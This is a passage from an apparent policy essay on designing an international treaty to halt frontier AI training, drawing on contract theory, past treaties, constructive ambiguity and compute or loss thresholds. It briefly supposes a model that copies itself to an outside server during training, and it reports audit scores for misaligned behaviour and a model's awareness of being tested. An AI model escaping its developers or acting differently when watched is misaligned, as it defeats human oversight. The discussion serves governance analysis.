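In *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999), Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole argue that unforeseen events matter less than this theory assumes. In the theory's models, the parties decide how much to invest by working out what they expect to gain. Maskin and Tirole argue that parties who can do this can also write a contract that specifies how much each gains in each case, then fill in the physical details when the time comes. A and B could agree that B receives 11 of the 16, whatever the halt turns out to require.

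Getting both sides to report the details truthfully is difficult, but Maskin and Tirole have a scheme for it. In Hart's coal-mine version, the mine's manager states what clean coal costs to produce. Say the true cost is 6 and the manager claims 8. The power plant may challenge the claim and say the cost is 6. The manager then pays a large fine to a third party and must choose whether to supply coal at 7. A manager whose cost was 8 would refuse. If the manager accepts, the claim was false and the plant collects the fine. If the manager refuses, the challenge was false and the plant must also pay a fine. Knowing this, the manager tells the truth from the start.

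The main reply is that the parties can abandon the scheme and renegotiate. In Tirole's example, a researcher agrees to sell a client an invention that nobody can describe in advance. If the contract promises the researcher more than half of the invention's value, the client can refuse the invention, implying that it is useless, and then negotiate a new price. Because no court can tell who is at fault, the client always gets at least half. Similarly, A could complain that B's registry is not good enough, and B's promised 11 would fall back to 8.

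In *Incomplete Contracts and Renegotiation* (1988), Hart and Moore concluded that the freedom to replace a contract severely limits any revision mechanism built into it. Segal (1999) showed that when the parties cannot rule out renegotiation and the number of possible future trades is large, even the best long-term contract does little better than an incomplete one. Hart and Moore responded directly to Maskin and Tirole in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999), with a model meant to give the theory a rigorous basis.

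Maskin and Tirole replied that rational parties could find ways to commit themselves not to renegotiate. They added that their result survives renegotiation if the parties are even slightly averse to risk. Hart has since conceded that the defence relies on strong assumptions, including that the parties are indifferent to risk and cannot bring in a third party. His explanation is now that people are not fully rational. Eighteen years after Maskin and Tirole's article, Hart knew of no contract that used such a scheme.

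The renegotiation reply looks stronger between states than between firms, because two governments can replace any treaty between them by consent. Neither is likely to pay a third party a fine big enough to matter, least of all in an emergency. The scheme also requires both sides to know the truth, but A does not know what B's registry costs. Maskin and Tirole's work is still useful to the drafter because it shows that not knowing what the danger will be is a poor excuse for leaving the division of gains open. A and B can agree in 2027 on who bears which share of the cost of a halt without knowing which capability will trigger it.

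A compromise is to limit in advance what the parties can later decide. In *Agreeing Now to Agree Later*, Hart and Moore treat a contract as a list of outcomes. The parties promise not to consider anything off the list and bargain freely over what is on it. A shorter list protects early investments better but may exclude what later proves to be the best outcome. A and B could rule out any later decision to close the registry or send the inspectors home, and leave the rest to bargaining. B would then know that its 10 could not become worthless.

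### From firms to states

Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt brought the theory into international relations with *Contracting States* (2009), a book about agreements in which one state gives another rights over territory or installations, such as overseas bases. Governments that cannot agree on a permanent arrangement sign a limited one and expect to bargain again. The host usually keeps the residual right to decide what the agreement leaves open, and its bargaining position improves as the other state invests. The United States, for example, relied on an air base at Manas, in Kyrgyzstan, to supply its forces in Afghanistan. In early 2009 Kyrgyzstan moved to close the base, and by the summer the United States had agreed to raise the annual rent from $17.4 million to $60 million. The power plant could have bought the mine, but states cannot normally buy each other, so they have to divide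 the decisions between them in the treaty's clauses.

Scholars of trade agreements have studied how much to leave undecided. In a 2002 article, Pierpaolo Battigalli and Giovanni Maggi distinguished two ways a contract can be incomplete. Its clauses can be rigid, prescribing the same conduct whatever happens, or discretionary, leaving the conduct to the party. Both kinds save the work of specifying who must do what in which circumstances.

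In *Trade Agreements as Endogenously Incomplete Contracts*, Henrik Horn, Maggi and Robert Staiger used the idea to help explain why trade agreements put fixed ceilings on tariffs but leave governments much more freedom over domestic policy. There are many domestic policies, and the best choice among them keeps changing, so writing rules for all of them would take a great deal of work. But a government can use this freedom to get round the ceiling, for instance by subsidizing the firms that a tariff used to protect. The more it stands to gain by doing so, the more useful it is to add clauses on domestic policy.

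A halt could go wrong in the same way. A rigid ban on large training runs is easy to write. But if each state kept discretion over research, laboratories could move staff from large runs to improving algorithms, and the ban would achieve less every month.

Governments, unlike firms, also face elections. If A's voters choose a new government in late 2028, the government that faces the danger in January 2030 may not be the one that signed. *Reelection and Renegotiation* (Buisseret and Bernhardt, 2018) models a government that bargains with a foreign one before and after an election, with the first deal as the starting point for the second round. A hostile successor can do well in that round because its threat to walk away is believable. The foreign government may therefore offer a friendly incumbent more than it needs to, both to help the incumbent win and to leave a deal that a successor would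 rather keep. A hostile incumbent signs only if the election is not too close.

All of this assumes that voters respond to the deal. If they do not, Buisseret and Bernhardt find that the two governments sign only if the deal yields an immediate joint gain, whoever they expect to hold power later. This is a problem for a standby agreement, which imposes burdens from the first inspection and may not bring benefits for years.

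### What applies when talks fail

Most procedures for filling gaps end in a negotiation, and the outcome depends heavily on what happens if the negotiation fails. Smith and Hayes (1997), in *The Shadow of the Polls*, call this the reversion point. In their model, a deal lasts only as long as both sides support it, and each side knows that today's deal will affect the next round.

Suppose that in 2030 A and B are revising a rule, that a new rule is worth 20 to them together, and that they split the gains from agreement evenly. The treaty might keep the old rule in force until they agree. If that rule is out of date and lets A carry on training, failed talks might be worth 6 to A and 2 to B. Agreement then adds 12, so A ends up with 12 and B with 8. If the treaty instead requires both to stop all covered training until they agree, failed talks might be worth 0 to A and 4 to B, because A's lead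 stops growing. Agreement then adds 16, so A ends up with 8 and B with 12. The second provision shifts 4 from A to B, even though the voting rule is the same and the talks succeed in both cases.

A can respond by threatening to leave. If ending the treaty would be worth 3 to A and 1 to B, A would prefer that to a stop worth nothing to it. Its threat is therefore credible, and the two bargain from 3 and 1, with A getting 11 and B getting 9. A harsh default helps B only as long as A would rather accept it than leave. Buisseret and Bernhardt cite the example of Margaret Thatcher, who is reported to have won back two-thirds of Britain's contribution to the European Community's budget in 1984 by threatening to withhold all of it.

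For a halt, the default must also be safe, because A and B may be stuck with it for months. An old rule that permits dangerous training is not safe, even if the split is fair. A total stop is safer, but A may refuse to sign a treaty that lets B cause one just by declining to agree. A stricter version of the existing rule, written in advance, would be less harsh on A and still give both a reason to settle.

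### Two procedures that work

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, lets its parties adjust the timetable for any chemical already on its lists. They base these adjustments on reports from expert panels, which review the science and technology at least every four years. The parties must try for consensus. If that fails, two-thirds of those voting can decide, provided that they include a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every party without ratification, normally six months after the official notice, and a state that objects can avoid it only by leaving the treaty.

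The original treaty required industrialized countries to halve their use of CFCs, the main ozone-depleting chemicals, by the end of the 1990s. An adjustment in 1990 replaced this with a complete phase-out by 2000, and another in 1992 brought the date forward to 1996. The parties have so far reached their adjustments by consensus. The possibility of a vote probably helped, since a state that can be outvoted has less reason to hold out. But industry was also finding substitutes faster than expected.

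The voting rule itself has changed. The 1987 text required a two-thirds majority that represented at least half of the parties' total consumption of the listed chemicals, which favored the big consumers. Developing countries won the double majority in 1990, in the same negotiations that created a fund to help them comply.

Adding a new chemical instead requires an amendment, which binds only the states that ratify it. Governments first proposed adding HFCs, the greenhouse gases that had replaced many of the older chemicals, in 2009. They agreed on an amendment in 2016, it took effect in 2019, and the United States ratified it in 2022. A and B should therefore list covered activities broadly at signature, with loose limits on those that do not worry them yet, because they can quickly change limits only for activities already on the list.

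The Chemical Weapons Convention treats silence as consent to technical or administrative changes to its annexes, which hold the lists of controlled chemicals and the inspection rules. The head of the treaty's agency has 60 days to evaluate a proposed change, and the Executive Council has 90 days to make a recommendation. If the Council recommends the change and no state objects within another 90 days, the change is approved and takes effect 180 days after notice. If any state objects, the full Conference decides, by a two-thirds vote if consensus fails. Amending the main text is far harder, because one negative vote blocks it. The drafters also excluded from the quick procedure the rules on challenge inspections, which one state can demand on another's territory.

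In March 2018 attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury. The Chemical Weapons Convention banned such a use, but its list of the most tightly controlled chemicals did not include the Novichok agents. The United States, Canada and the Netherlands proposed adding them that October. Russia proposed a rival list. The treaty's member states accepted revised versions of both proposals in November 2019, and the changes took effect in June 2020.

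The procedure dealt with a bitter dispute between rivals, which most have not done, but it took twenty months, nearly three times A's lead over B. Even if nobody objects, the steps can take up to fourteen months. A halt treaty could borrow the rule that silence means consent, but it would need deadlines of days rather than the chemical treaty's months, or it would need to put changes into effect provisionally while the parties argue.

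### An annex left for later

The WHO Pandemic Agreement shows the risk of leaving a contested term for later. The World Health Assembly, the WHO's governing body, adopted the Agreement on 20 May 2025 without its most contested part, an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits. Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens and get access to the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. The Agreement opens for signature only after the Assembly adopts the annex, according to PAHO, the WHO's regional office for the Americas.

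The WHO (2025) reported that the Assembly had asked for a finished text by its 2026 session. The working group met in March, ran out of time and resumed in late April. According to the WHO (2026), the delegates agreed on 1 May that they needed longer. On 22 May the Assembly gave them another year.

In July the group considered two rival models, one from African states and one from the European Union, and chose neither. *PABS Annex to the WHO Pandemic Agreement* (Buder, 2026) reports that the models differ on where to hold the materials and data, on what terms to share them, and when a duty to share benefits should begin. Governments also disagree about whether the annex should contain full standard contracts for manufacturers or only minimum terms. *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) reports that in September they still had not agreed how to define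 a pathogen with pandemic potential, although delegates saw their positions converging. After the November round, WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026) repeated the target of May 2027. As of December 2026, nineteen months after the Agreement was adopted, no state can sign it.

The Assembly settled part of a procedure by naming a drafting body and a date, but it provided no fallback text. If the talks fail, there is no agreement, and the governments most comfortable without one can wait longest. The Assembly could adopt an annex by a two-thirds vote, but each government would then decide for itself whether to join, so outvoting the countries where the vaccine makers are would achieve little.

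States probably accepted the link between annex and signature because it gave developing countries leverage. If the main text had taken effect alone, wealthier states would have had what they wanted from it and little reason to finish the annex. Countries that supply pathogens also hope that control over samples will secure them vaccines. Love (2026), in *WHO PABS Annex Negotiations*, doubts that this leverage is reliable, because users can often get the same pathogen from another source. Love would attach the duty to share to the authorization and sale of the products, where governments have power over manufacturers.

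A and B would face the same choice over any annex they postpone. If the treaty cannot take effect without the annex, the side that cares less about the treaty can hold out. If it can, a side that is content with the main text has no reason to finish the annex. They can avoid both problems by attaching a provisional annex at signature that applies until they replace it. It can be crude, and neither side has to like it, as long as it is usable. Love's point that B gains nothing by threatening to withhold something A can get elsewhere also applies here.

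### Choosing the holder for A and B

| Who fills the gap | What happens in later bargaining | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each state for itself | A loses least from silence, because it has the most to train | Every gap is permission to carry on |
| The parties by consensus | Either can hold out, so the default decides who gains | Deadlock in an emergency |
| The parties by weighted vote | Power goes to whoever can assemble a majority | An outvoted state may leave |
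| A treaty agency | Neither state can hold out on questions within the agency's remit | Both must trust its staff, and it must have the facts |
| An arbitrator | The sides argue about the text and the evidence | Slow, and of little use on facts nobody can check |

Weighted voting is of little use with only two parties. Either both must agree, or one can outvote the other, and the party that can be outvoted will not sign. If allies join, the agreement could use something like the Montreal Protocol's double majority, requiring a majority in both A's group and B's.

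An arbitrator is a more familiar device. *(Re)discovering the continent*, the opening chapter of Koremenos's study, reports that about half of the treaties in its sample provide for settling disputes, by means ranging from friendly negotiation to compulsory adjudication. But governments resent a court that fills gaps in ways they did not expect. The United States complained that the WTO's appeal judges were going beyond the agreed text and blocked new appointments, and by December 2019 too few judges remained to hear appeals. An arbitrator also seems better suited to disputes about money than to deciding whether a new kind of training is dangerous. In *Overcoming contractual incompleteness*, Frydlinger and Hart suggest writing shared principles such as fairness into a contract to guide the parties in situations its terms don't cover. An arbitrator could apply those principles, though A and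 B might not feel bound by them in a crisis.

The right to fill gaps probably has to be split. If A and B can agree in 2027 on a formula for who pays, those questions should not reach any of these bodies. An agency can handle technical questions, on a short timetable and within bounds that the text sets. The hard case is an unlisted danger, where the agency has to act before the states have agreed on any response.

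MIRI wrote its thirty-day emergency rule for this kind of case. But the Executive Council must approve any extension unanimously, so if A and B were its only members, either could end an emergency measure after thirty days by refusing to extend it. The state with more to gain from training would be tempted to do so. If the measure instead stayed in force until both agreed to lift it, B could hold A to a measure that had turned out to be unnecessary, and A might refuse to sign.

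A fixed limit could make this tolerable. For example, the measure could stay in force for six months unless both states vote to end it, then lapse unless both vote to renew it. Because A's lead is slightly longer than six months, A would be risking most of it on the agency's judgment. The two states would have half a year to negotiate while neither was training.

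## When deliberately vague wording helps and when it fails

Negotiators who cannot agree on a term, or on who should decide it later, can still get an agreement signed by using deliberately vague wording that each side can read in its own way. Diplomats call this constructive ambiguity, a phrase usually credited to Henry Kissinger, the former US secretary of state.

Vague wording often reflects shared uncertainty rather than a hidden disagreement. If A and B write "chips of comparable performance" in 2027, they may not know which chips will exist in 2030. Neither has a rival list in mind, and their engineers would probably agree on most cases. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that some flexible wording tends to produce consensus even about unprecedented technology, and that trying to remove ambiguity can make law harder to apply to new inventions.

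In constructive ambiguity, the two sides already have conflicting answers, and nobody has the job of choosing between them. A blank that an agency must fill in every March is not constructive ambiguity, because both sides know who will decide.

Both sides usually know when wording is deliberately vague. Mikhail Troitskiy, a political analyst in Moscow, thinks ambiguity can do good if all sides knowingly consent to it, according to RealClearWorld's *Leveraging Ambiguity in Foreign Relations* (2018). They also have to judge how much ambiguity future leaders will tolerate. That is hard, as shown by the 1972 ABM Treaty on missile defences, which the United States reinterpreted thirteen years after signing it.

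### How drafters do it

The simplest device is a phrase with two readings. In the talks that led to the 1994 peace treaty between Israel and Jordan, Jordan wanted Israel to recognise its water rights. Israel wanted only to divide up the water, because it feared that recognising rights would lead to further claims. They settled on "rightful allocations", which gave Jordan its reference to rights, while the allocations were whatever the two sides had agreed (Fischhendler, Wolf and Eckstein, 2019, *The Role of Creative Language in Addressing Political Asymmetries*).

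Drafters can also leave a disputed point out of the text. Some of Jordan's water was to come from Lake Kinneret (the Sea of Galilee), but Israel denied that Jordan had any claim to the lake. Their peace treaty therefore never names the lake and gives the source as the Jordan River just upstream of a set of gates.

*Agreeing to Disagree* (Byers, 2004) collects other examples. After Israeli commandos freed hostages at Entebbe in Uganda in 1976, governments negotiated a convention against hostage-taking that neither grants nor denies a right to carry out such raids. The world trade agreement on intellectual property lets states exclude plants from patents, but then obliges them to protect plant varieties by patents or some other effective system. In 1975 the UN General Assembly went further and adopted two resolutions on Korea on the same day. One called the armistice indispensable to peace,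 and the other stated that a durable peace could not be expected while the armistice continued as it was.

Differences between the language versions of a text can also make it ambiguous. Security Council Resolution 242, which followed the Arab-Israeli war of June 1967, calls in English for Israeli forces to withdraw "from territories occupied in the recent conflict". The French text reads *des territoires occupés*, "from the occupied territories", which suggests all of them. The French jurist Guy de Lacharrière, whom Byers quotes, wrote that some delegates would accept only the English version and others only the French.

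### What it buys

Vague wording mainly helps governments get an agreement signed, but it also helps them defend it at home. Fischhendler (2008), in *Ambiguity in Transboundary Environmental Dispute Resolution*, found that Israeli and Jordanian negotiators included some ambiguities so that each side could present the treaty differently to its own public, and others so that they could adjust the water shares in a crisis without renegotiating the treaty. Fischhendler links these choices to unequal power, high uncertainty and a large loss of sovereignty, and A and B would face all three.

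Vague wording also gives the parties more time. Byers cites the lawyer Richard Bilder's argument that even a vague text gives later talks a framework, whereas positions may harden if the parties put off the whole subject. But a vague text can favour one side. The plant clause belongs to an agreement meant to spread strict intellectual property rules, so Byers expects later talks to favour protection. If a halt treaty's stated purpose is to prevent a loss of control over AI, a party that wants to keep training should expect vague terms to count against it.

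### Four cases and their outcomes

Resolution 242 set no date for Israel's withdrawal. It left the next steps to a UN envoy, whose mission failed, and war broke out again in 1973. Still, Egypt and Israel could both treat the resolution as a basis for talks, and under their 1979 peace treaty Israel returned the whole of Sinai. Later negotiations with Jordan and the Palestinians also invoked it. Almost sixty years later, governments still disagree about how much of the other territory it requires Israel to leave. The ambiguity gave them a text they could all cite, and it lasted because the resolution did not require anyone to act by a particular date.

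The Good Friday Agreement of April 1998 largely ended thirty years of violence in Northern Ireland. It set up a government in which unionists would share power with Sinn Féin, the party allied with the Irish Republican Army (IRA). The parties promised to "use any influence they may have" to get paramilitary groups to disarm within two years of the referendums on the agreement. The text left unclear whether the IRA had to start disarming before Sinn Féin took office. Unionist leaders insisted that it did, and Tony Blair, the British prime minister, gave them a letter stating that disarmament should begin straight away. Sinn Féin replied that it had promised only to use its influence.

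That was enough to win the referendums, but the two sides then disputed whether the IRA had to start disarming before the new government could form. The dispute delayed the government until December 1999, and Britain suspended it ten weeks later because the IRA had not started to disarm. The IRA put its first weapons beyond use in October 2001 and finished in September 2005, more than five years late. An independent commission could verify disarmament but could not order it or decide who sat in government. The agreement survived partly because the IRA's ceasefire held, so both sides could tolerate the delay.

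The Israel-Jordan treaty contained both harmless and harmful ambiguities. The phrase "rightful allocations" caused relatively little trouble because an annex gave the main quantities in figures. The annex also promised Jordan an extra 50 million cubic metres of drinkable water a year, but it obliged the two countries only to "cooperate in finding sources" (National Academy of Sciences, *Water for the Future*, 1999) and did not specify who would pay. A committee with three members from each side had a year to write a plan, which both governments would have to approve.

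According to *What constitutes an equitable water share* (Talozi, Altz-Stamm and colleagues, 2019), the treaty's silence about payment helped Israel and Jordan ratify it and then led to a "mini-crisis". In 1997 Israel agreed to supply half the amount for three years, until a desalination plant could be built, but Jordan was still getting half in 2019.

The treaty had no rule for droughts either. In March 1999, with the Yarmouk River at its lowest since 1908, Israel had already cut its own farmers' water by a quarter and told Jordan that it would have to reduce deliveries. Jordan rejected the plan, and Kalman (1999), in *Jordan rejects Israeli plan for less water, cites '94 peace treaty*, described relations as in crisis. The joint committee eventually worked out temporary terms. The two countries are in dispute over water again in 2026, but Ynetnews reports that this is over a separate agreement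 that lapsed in November 2025.

Resolution 1441 lasted the shortest time as a common position. The Security Council adopted it unanimously in November 2002, after eight weeks of negotiation. It found Iraq in "material breach" of its duty to disarm and threatened "serious consequences". If inspectors reported further violations, the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. Britain argued that a breach revived the Council's 1990 authorisation to use force, and that "consider" did not mean "decide", so no new vote was necessary. Opponents replied that the text lacked the usual phrase for authorising force, "all necessary means". The United States and Britain invaded in March 2003, and no court had jurisdiction to rule on which reading was right.

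### Byers's defence

Byers thinks that the Council's members chose ambiguous wording deliberately. The opponents of war got inspections and a delay. When they could not stop the war, the ambiguity limited the harm to international law, because Washington and London could rely on Council resolutions instead of claiming a broad new right to strike first. Byers reports that the French ambassador advised the White House to drop its attempt at another resolution and agree to disagree. He calls ambiguity a "safety valve" that gives states more time, but not a panacea. In *Still agreeing to disagree* (2021), Byers extends the argument to resolutions on Libya and Syria and denies that such wording is a design weakness.

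This is a persuasive account of why governments sign vague texts, but it is much weaker as advice for a halt, because the benefit Byers describes went to the legal order, while the wording did not restrain the states that wanted to act. If A finishes a dangerous training run under a plausible reading of the treaty, the treaty has failed, even if the run does little damage to international law. McLaughlin and Schmitt (2017), in *The need for clarity in international cyber law*, take the opposite view about cyber operations, arguing that legal ambiguity may tempt states in the short term but is a poor operational choice. A halt seems closer to their subject, since training can also cross borders unseen and leave little time for legal analysis.

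Byers's best argument for ambiguous text is that the alternative is often no text. But A and B could sign clear inspection duties in 2027 even if they cannot agree on what would oblige them to stop. They would then know that they had no halt, which is safer than B shutting down its laboratories because of a promise that A reads differently.

### What flexible wording does to compliance

Cases like these cannot show that vagueness causes weak compliance, because negotiators tend to be vague about whatever is hardest to do. *The Language of Compromise in International Agreements* (Linos and Pegram, 2016) avoids this problem by studying the Paris Principles, a non-binding UN standard for national human rights institutions, the public bodies that monitor a government's record. Four people drafted the standard behind the scenes at a three-day meeting in 1991, and governments endorsed it unchanged.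 Whether a safeguard got firm wording ("shall") or flexible wording ("may") was largely accidental.

Linos and Pegram checked institutions in 107 countries for 22 safeguards. The Principles recommend eight firmly and nine flexibly, and omit the other five. Among institutions founded after the meeting, the estimated chance of having a safeguard was 55% if the Principles omitted it and 74% if they recommended it firmly. A flexible recommendation made no detectable difference compared with omission.

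The gap was widest in authoritarian states, where an institution had a 42% chance of having a safeguard that the Principles omitted and an 81% chance of having one they firmly recommended. Flexible wording may even have done harm there. About 64% of the institutions that authoritarian states founded before the meeting had a typical flexibly recommended safeguard, compared with 44% of those founded afterwards. Linos and Pegram suspect that governments put their effort into the clauses that outsiders could check. In a summary for Good Authority, they describe a Chilean minister who defended leaving out the power to hear individual complaints by pointing out that the Principles did not treat it as essential.

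The before-and-after result is less certain because it compares different countries and includes only 30 authoritarian states. Experts also rated the firmly worded safeguards as slightly more important. The study measured what governments wrote into their institutions' charters, under a standard that no rival state would retaliate to enforce, so its findings may not reveal much about two powers watching each other's data centres. Still, the incentive it describes would exist in a halt. If a clause stated that A and B "should" restrain research on better algorithms, laboratories might move staff into that research as readily as if there were no clause.

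### How a vague clause comes apart

Suppose states A and B sign an agreement in 2027 with this clause: "If frontier training poses a significant risk, the parties shall pause it." A tells its legislature that "pause" means starting no new runs, while B tells its own that it means stopping all training. The difference has no effect for three years.

In January 2030 one of A's laboratories finds that a model in training has copied itself to an outside server. The run has five weeks left. The laboratory must either switch off the cluster or keep it on, and neither choice is ambiguous. Both governments accept that the risk is significant, but A cancels only its next run and lets the current one finish, while B shuts down everything.

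B's inspectors then report that A's cluster is drawing full power. B concludes that A has broken the treaty and starts a new training run, which is forbidden on either reading. A had kept its promise as it understood it, so it concludes that B is the one in breach and reinstates the run it had cancelled. Nobody has the authority to say what "pause" means. The vague wording had given both governments cover at home, but it now makes things worse, because each would have to admit that it had misdescribed the treaty in 2027.

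A calmer B might allow for honest disagreement about the text, but it would then struggle to recognise cheating. Suppose B initially sees a 10% chance that A means to cheat, and a cheating A would certainly keep training. If the text is clear, an honest A would keep training only by mistake, perhaps 2% of the time. When B sees the cluster running, the probability that A is cheating rises to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.02), or about 85%. If the text is vague and an honest A would keep training half the time, the probability rises only to 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5), or about 18%. B must then either punish a partner that is probably honest or let a possible cheat finish its training run. Better inspectors would not help, because B already knows that the cluster is running.

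Fischhendler (2008), in *When Ambiguity in Treaty Design Becomes Destructive*, found that when politics and water supplies were unstable, Israel and Jordan treated clarifying their treaty as part of a wider quarrel, which made it much harder. Past a threshold, a disagreement over ambiguous wording could quickly become a conflict. There were early signs of this, which suggests that A and B should take up small differences over wording while they are still easy to settle.

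### A test for halt clauses

The ambiguities lasted when they concerned aims or status, such as whether Jordan had a right to the water, but broke down when they concerned what someone had to do next, such as disarm, pay for water or wait for another vote. Northern Ireland had years to work out who should go first, and Israel and Jordan had many months to settle who would pay, but an AI training run can finish in weeks.

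Vague wording is tolerable in a halt treaty's statements of aims and status, but dangerous in any term that tells someone what to do within hours or days. To decide whether a term needs precise wording, a drafter can ask if the head of a data centre would act differently tomorrow depending on which reading was correct.

| Wording | One reading | Another reading | Result of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
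| "Significant risk" | Serious harm is likely soon | Developers might lose control of a model | Tolerable in the preamble; in the trigger, someone must have the power to decide |
| "Pause" | Start no new runs | Stop current runs as well | Dangerous; the text must state what stops and by what hour |
| "Under human control" | A person can switch the system off | A person approves each important action | Tolerable as an aim; dangerous as a condition for keeping a system running |
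| "Shared responsibility for safety" | Both sides owe the same | The leader owes more | Tolerable if other clauses set the duties and costs |

Diplomats already use the phrase "under human control". At the White House in September 2026, Xi Jinping urged that AI stay under human control, while Donald Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two met again in Shenzhen on 19 November and agreed on "minimum guardrails", BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) gives China's account, which was that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control".

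The American account was narrower. The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Even his wording could be read two ways. *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him referring to human involvement in "any military decisions" and then to a ban on autonomy in "major military actions". A system that shoots down small drones without human involvement would break the first rule but perhaps not the second.

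Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks included the leaders' agreement to keep humans in control of military AI. Udinmwen (2026) added in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the agreement would work.

This wording passes the test as a statement of aims. It let both leaders announce something without requiring anyone to change what they were doing right away. It would cause trouble if A and B copied it into a halt treaty as the condition for continuing to train. A could argue that a training run managed by AI agents was under human control because an engineer could stop it, and B could answer that no human had approved the agents' decisions.

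The two governments' vocabulary carries a similar risk. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, the White House said in September that the leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence". Researchers usually use "super intelligence" only for systems far beyond human ability. A halt on "super intelligence" could therefore cover all AI, including spam filters, or only systems that nobody has built yet.

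A and B could find most of these problems before they sign. Each delegation would take the same twenty invented incidents and separately write down, in its own language, what the draft required its laboratories to do in the first 48 hours. Wherever the answers differed, the negotiators would have to agree on clearer words or name someone to decide.

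## Defining the training that a halt would stop

When a halt begins, the head of a data centre has only hours to work out which jobs to switch off, so the definition of covered training has to be precise. But A and B are writing it in January 2027, three years before anyone uses it, and a precise description of today's methods will probably miss some of those used in 2030.

### What a treaty could measure

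Developers make a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict huge amounts of text and other data. In post-training, developers adjust the model, largely through reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards it for solving problems or completing tasks. A drafter could define the training a halt covers by the size of either stage, by the hardware a laboratory holds, or by how capable the model is.

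| Measure | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Total training FLOP | Large runs, whatever their stated purpose | Small, efficient runs |
| Post-training FLOP | Further training of a model that already exists | Gains from a better pretrained model |
| Hardware held | The capacity for a large run, before it starts | What the chips are doing |
| Measured capability | Strong models, however their developers made them | Everything until there is a model to test |
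| Predictive accuracy (perplexity) | Better pretrained models, early in their development | Most gains from RL |

Total training FLOP was a fair guide to a model's capability while bigger pretraining runs produced most of the progress. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, companies made little headway with bigger runs after GPT-4 and turned to large amounts of RL on existing models, which produced OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5. Pretraining and RL also turn computing power into capability at different rates, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies*. Adding 10^23 FLOP of RL to a model trained with 10^24 FLOP raises the total by only a tenth, but may greatly change what the model can do.

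Models also give better answers when they reason for longer, which takes more computing power during use but no more during training. In *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, Caputo (2025) warned that the AI laws then being prepared around the world largely assumed that larger pretraining was the way to more advanced AI.

A limit based on measured capability avoids these problems. The Epoch Capabilities Index, for example, merges the results of many tests into one score, which reflects a model's RL and reasoning as well as its pretraining. But a developer has to train a model before anyone can test it, so a capability limit can only prevent runs after the one that crosses it.

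### OpenAI's proposal and Anthropic's reply

Perplexity measures how well a pretrained model predicts text it has not seen. If the model typically gives the correct next word a probability of one in four, its perplexity is 4. If it gives one in two, its perplexity is 2, so a lower perplexity means better prediction. Developers usually report the logarithm of this figure, which they call pretraining loss.

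In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed perplexity in November as a measure that all developers could share. They would agree on common limits and not pass each one until they could understand and monitor their models well enough to continue. Pachocki also published OpenAI's figures from a test on the company's source code. KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) lists a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model that solved several long-open mathematical problems. Pachocki expects abilities that will change the field to emerge at a loss between 0.70 and 0.68, but doesn't know which ones.

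Eight days later, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief executive and president, backed perplexity as the measure for limits on superintelligence. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that their post did not specify what the first limit would be, who would check it, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke it.

A loss limit is attractive for a halt because a developer can measure loss before RL begins, and so could stop before the model acquires most of its practical skills. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) agreed that loss is an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks to using it as a limit.

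The first drawback of a limit on loss is that it ignores RL. A Chinese article on the essay, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), gives the figures. GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's version of the capabilities index. The later o3 had a loss of 0.902 and scored 149, while GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, and scored only 137. A limit at 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the stronger model.

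Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. Small changes near the end of pretraining can make the loss look worse without weakening the finished model, and customers don't pay for low loss. To look weaker on capability tests, a company would have to sell a worse product or lie. This is less reassuring in an agreement between states, because a military laboratory doesn't depend on customers.

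The third drawback is that a cap on pretraining would push laboratories towards heavier RL on smaller models, which Kaplan considers more dangerous. In Anthropic's automated audits of four recent models, scores for misaligned behaviour fell from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5, built on the weakest pretrained model, to 2.67 for Fable 5.2, built on the strongest. Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, partly because Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested.

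This third objection applies only to a cap on pretraining, because under a halt on both stages developers could not shift to RL instead. The other two objections still apply, and a treaty would add another problem. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that perplexity scores depend on the training data and on how each model splits text into pieces, so they are hard to compare across developers. A and B would need a common test, but A would not give B its private source code to use as one, and a public test would soon end up in somebody's training data.

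Loss therefore seems more useful as evidence for inspectors than as a legal boundary for drafters. Kaplan's own proposal similarly keeps loss as an early warning and adds capability tests after post-training, along with measures of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

### The limits in MIRI's draft

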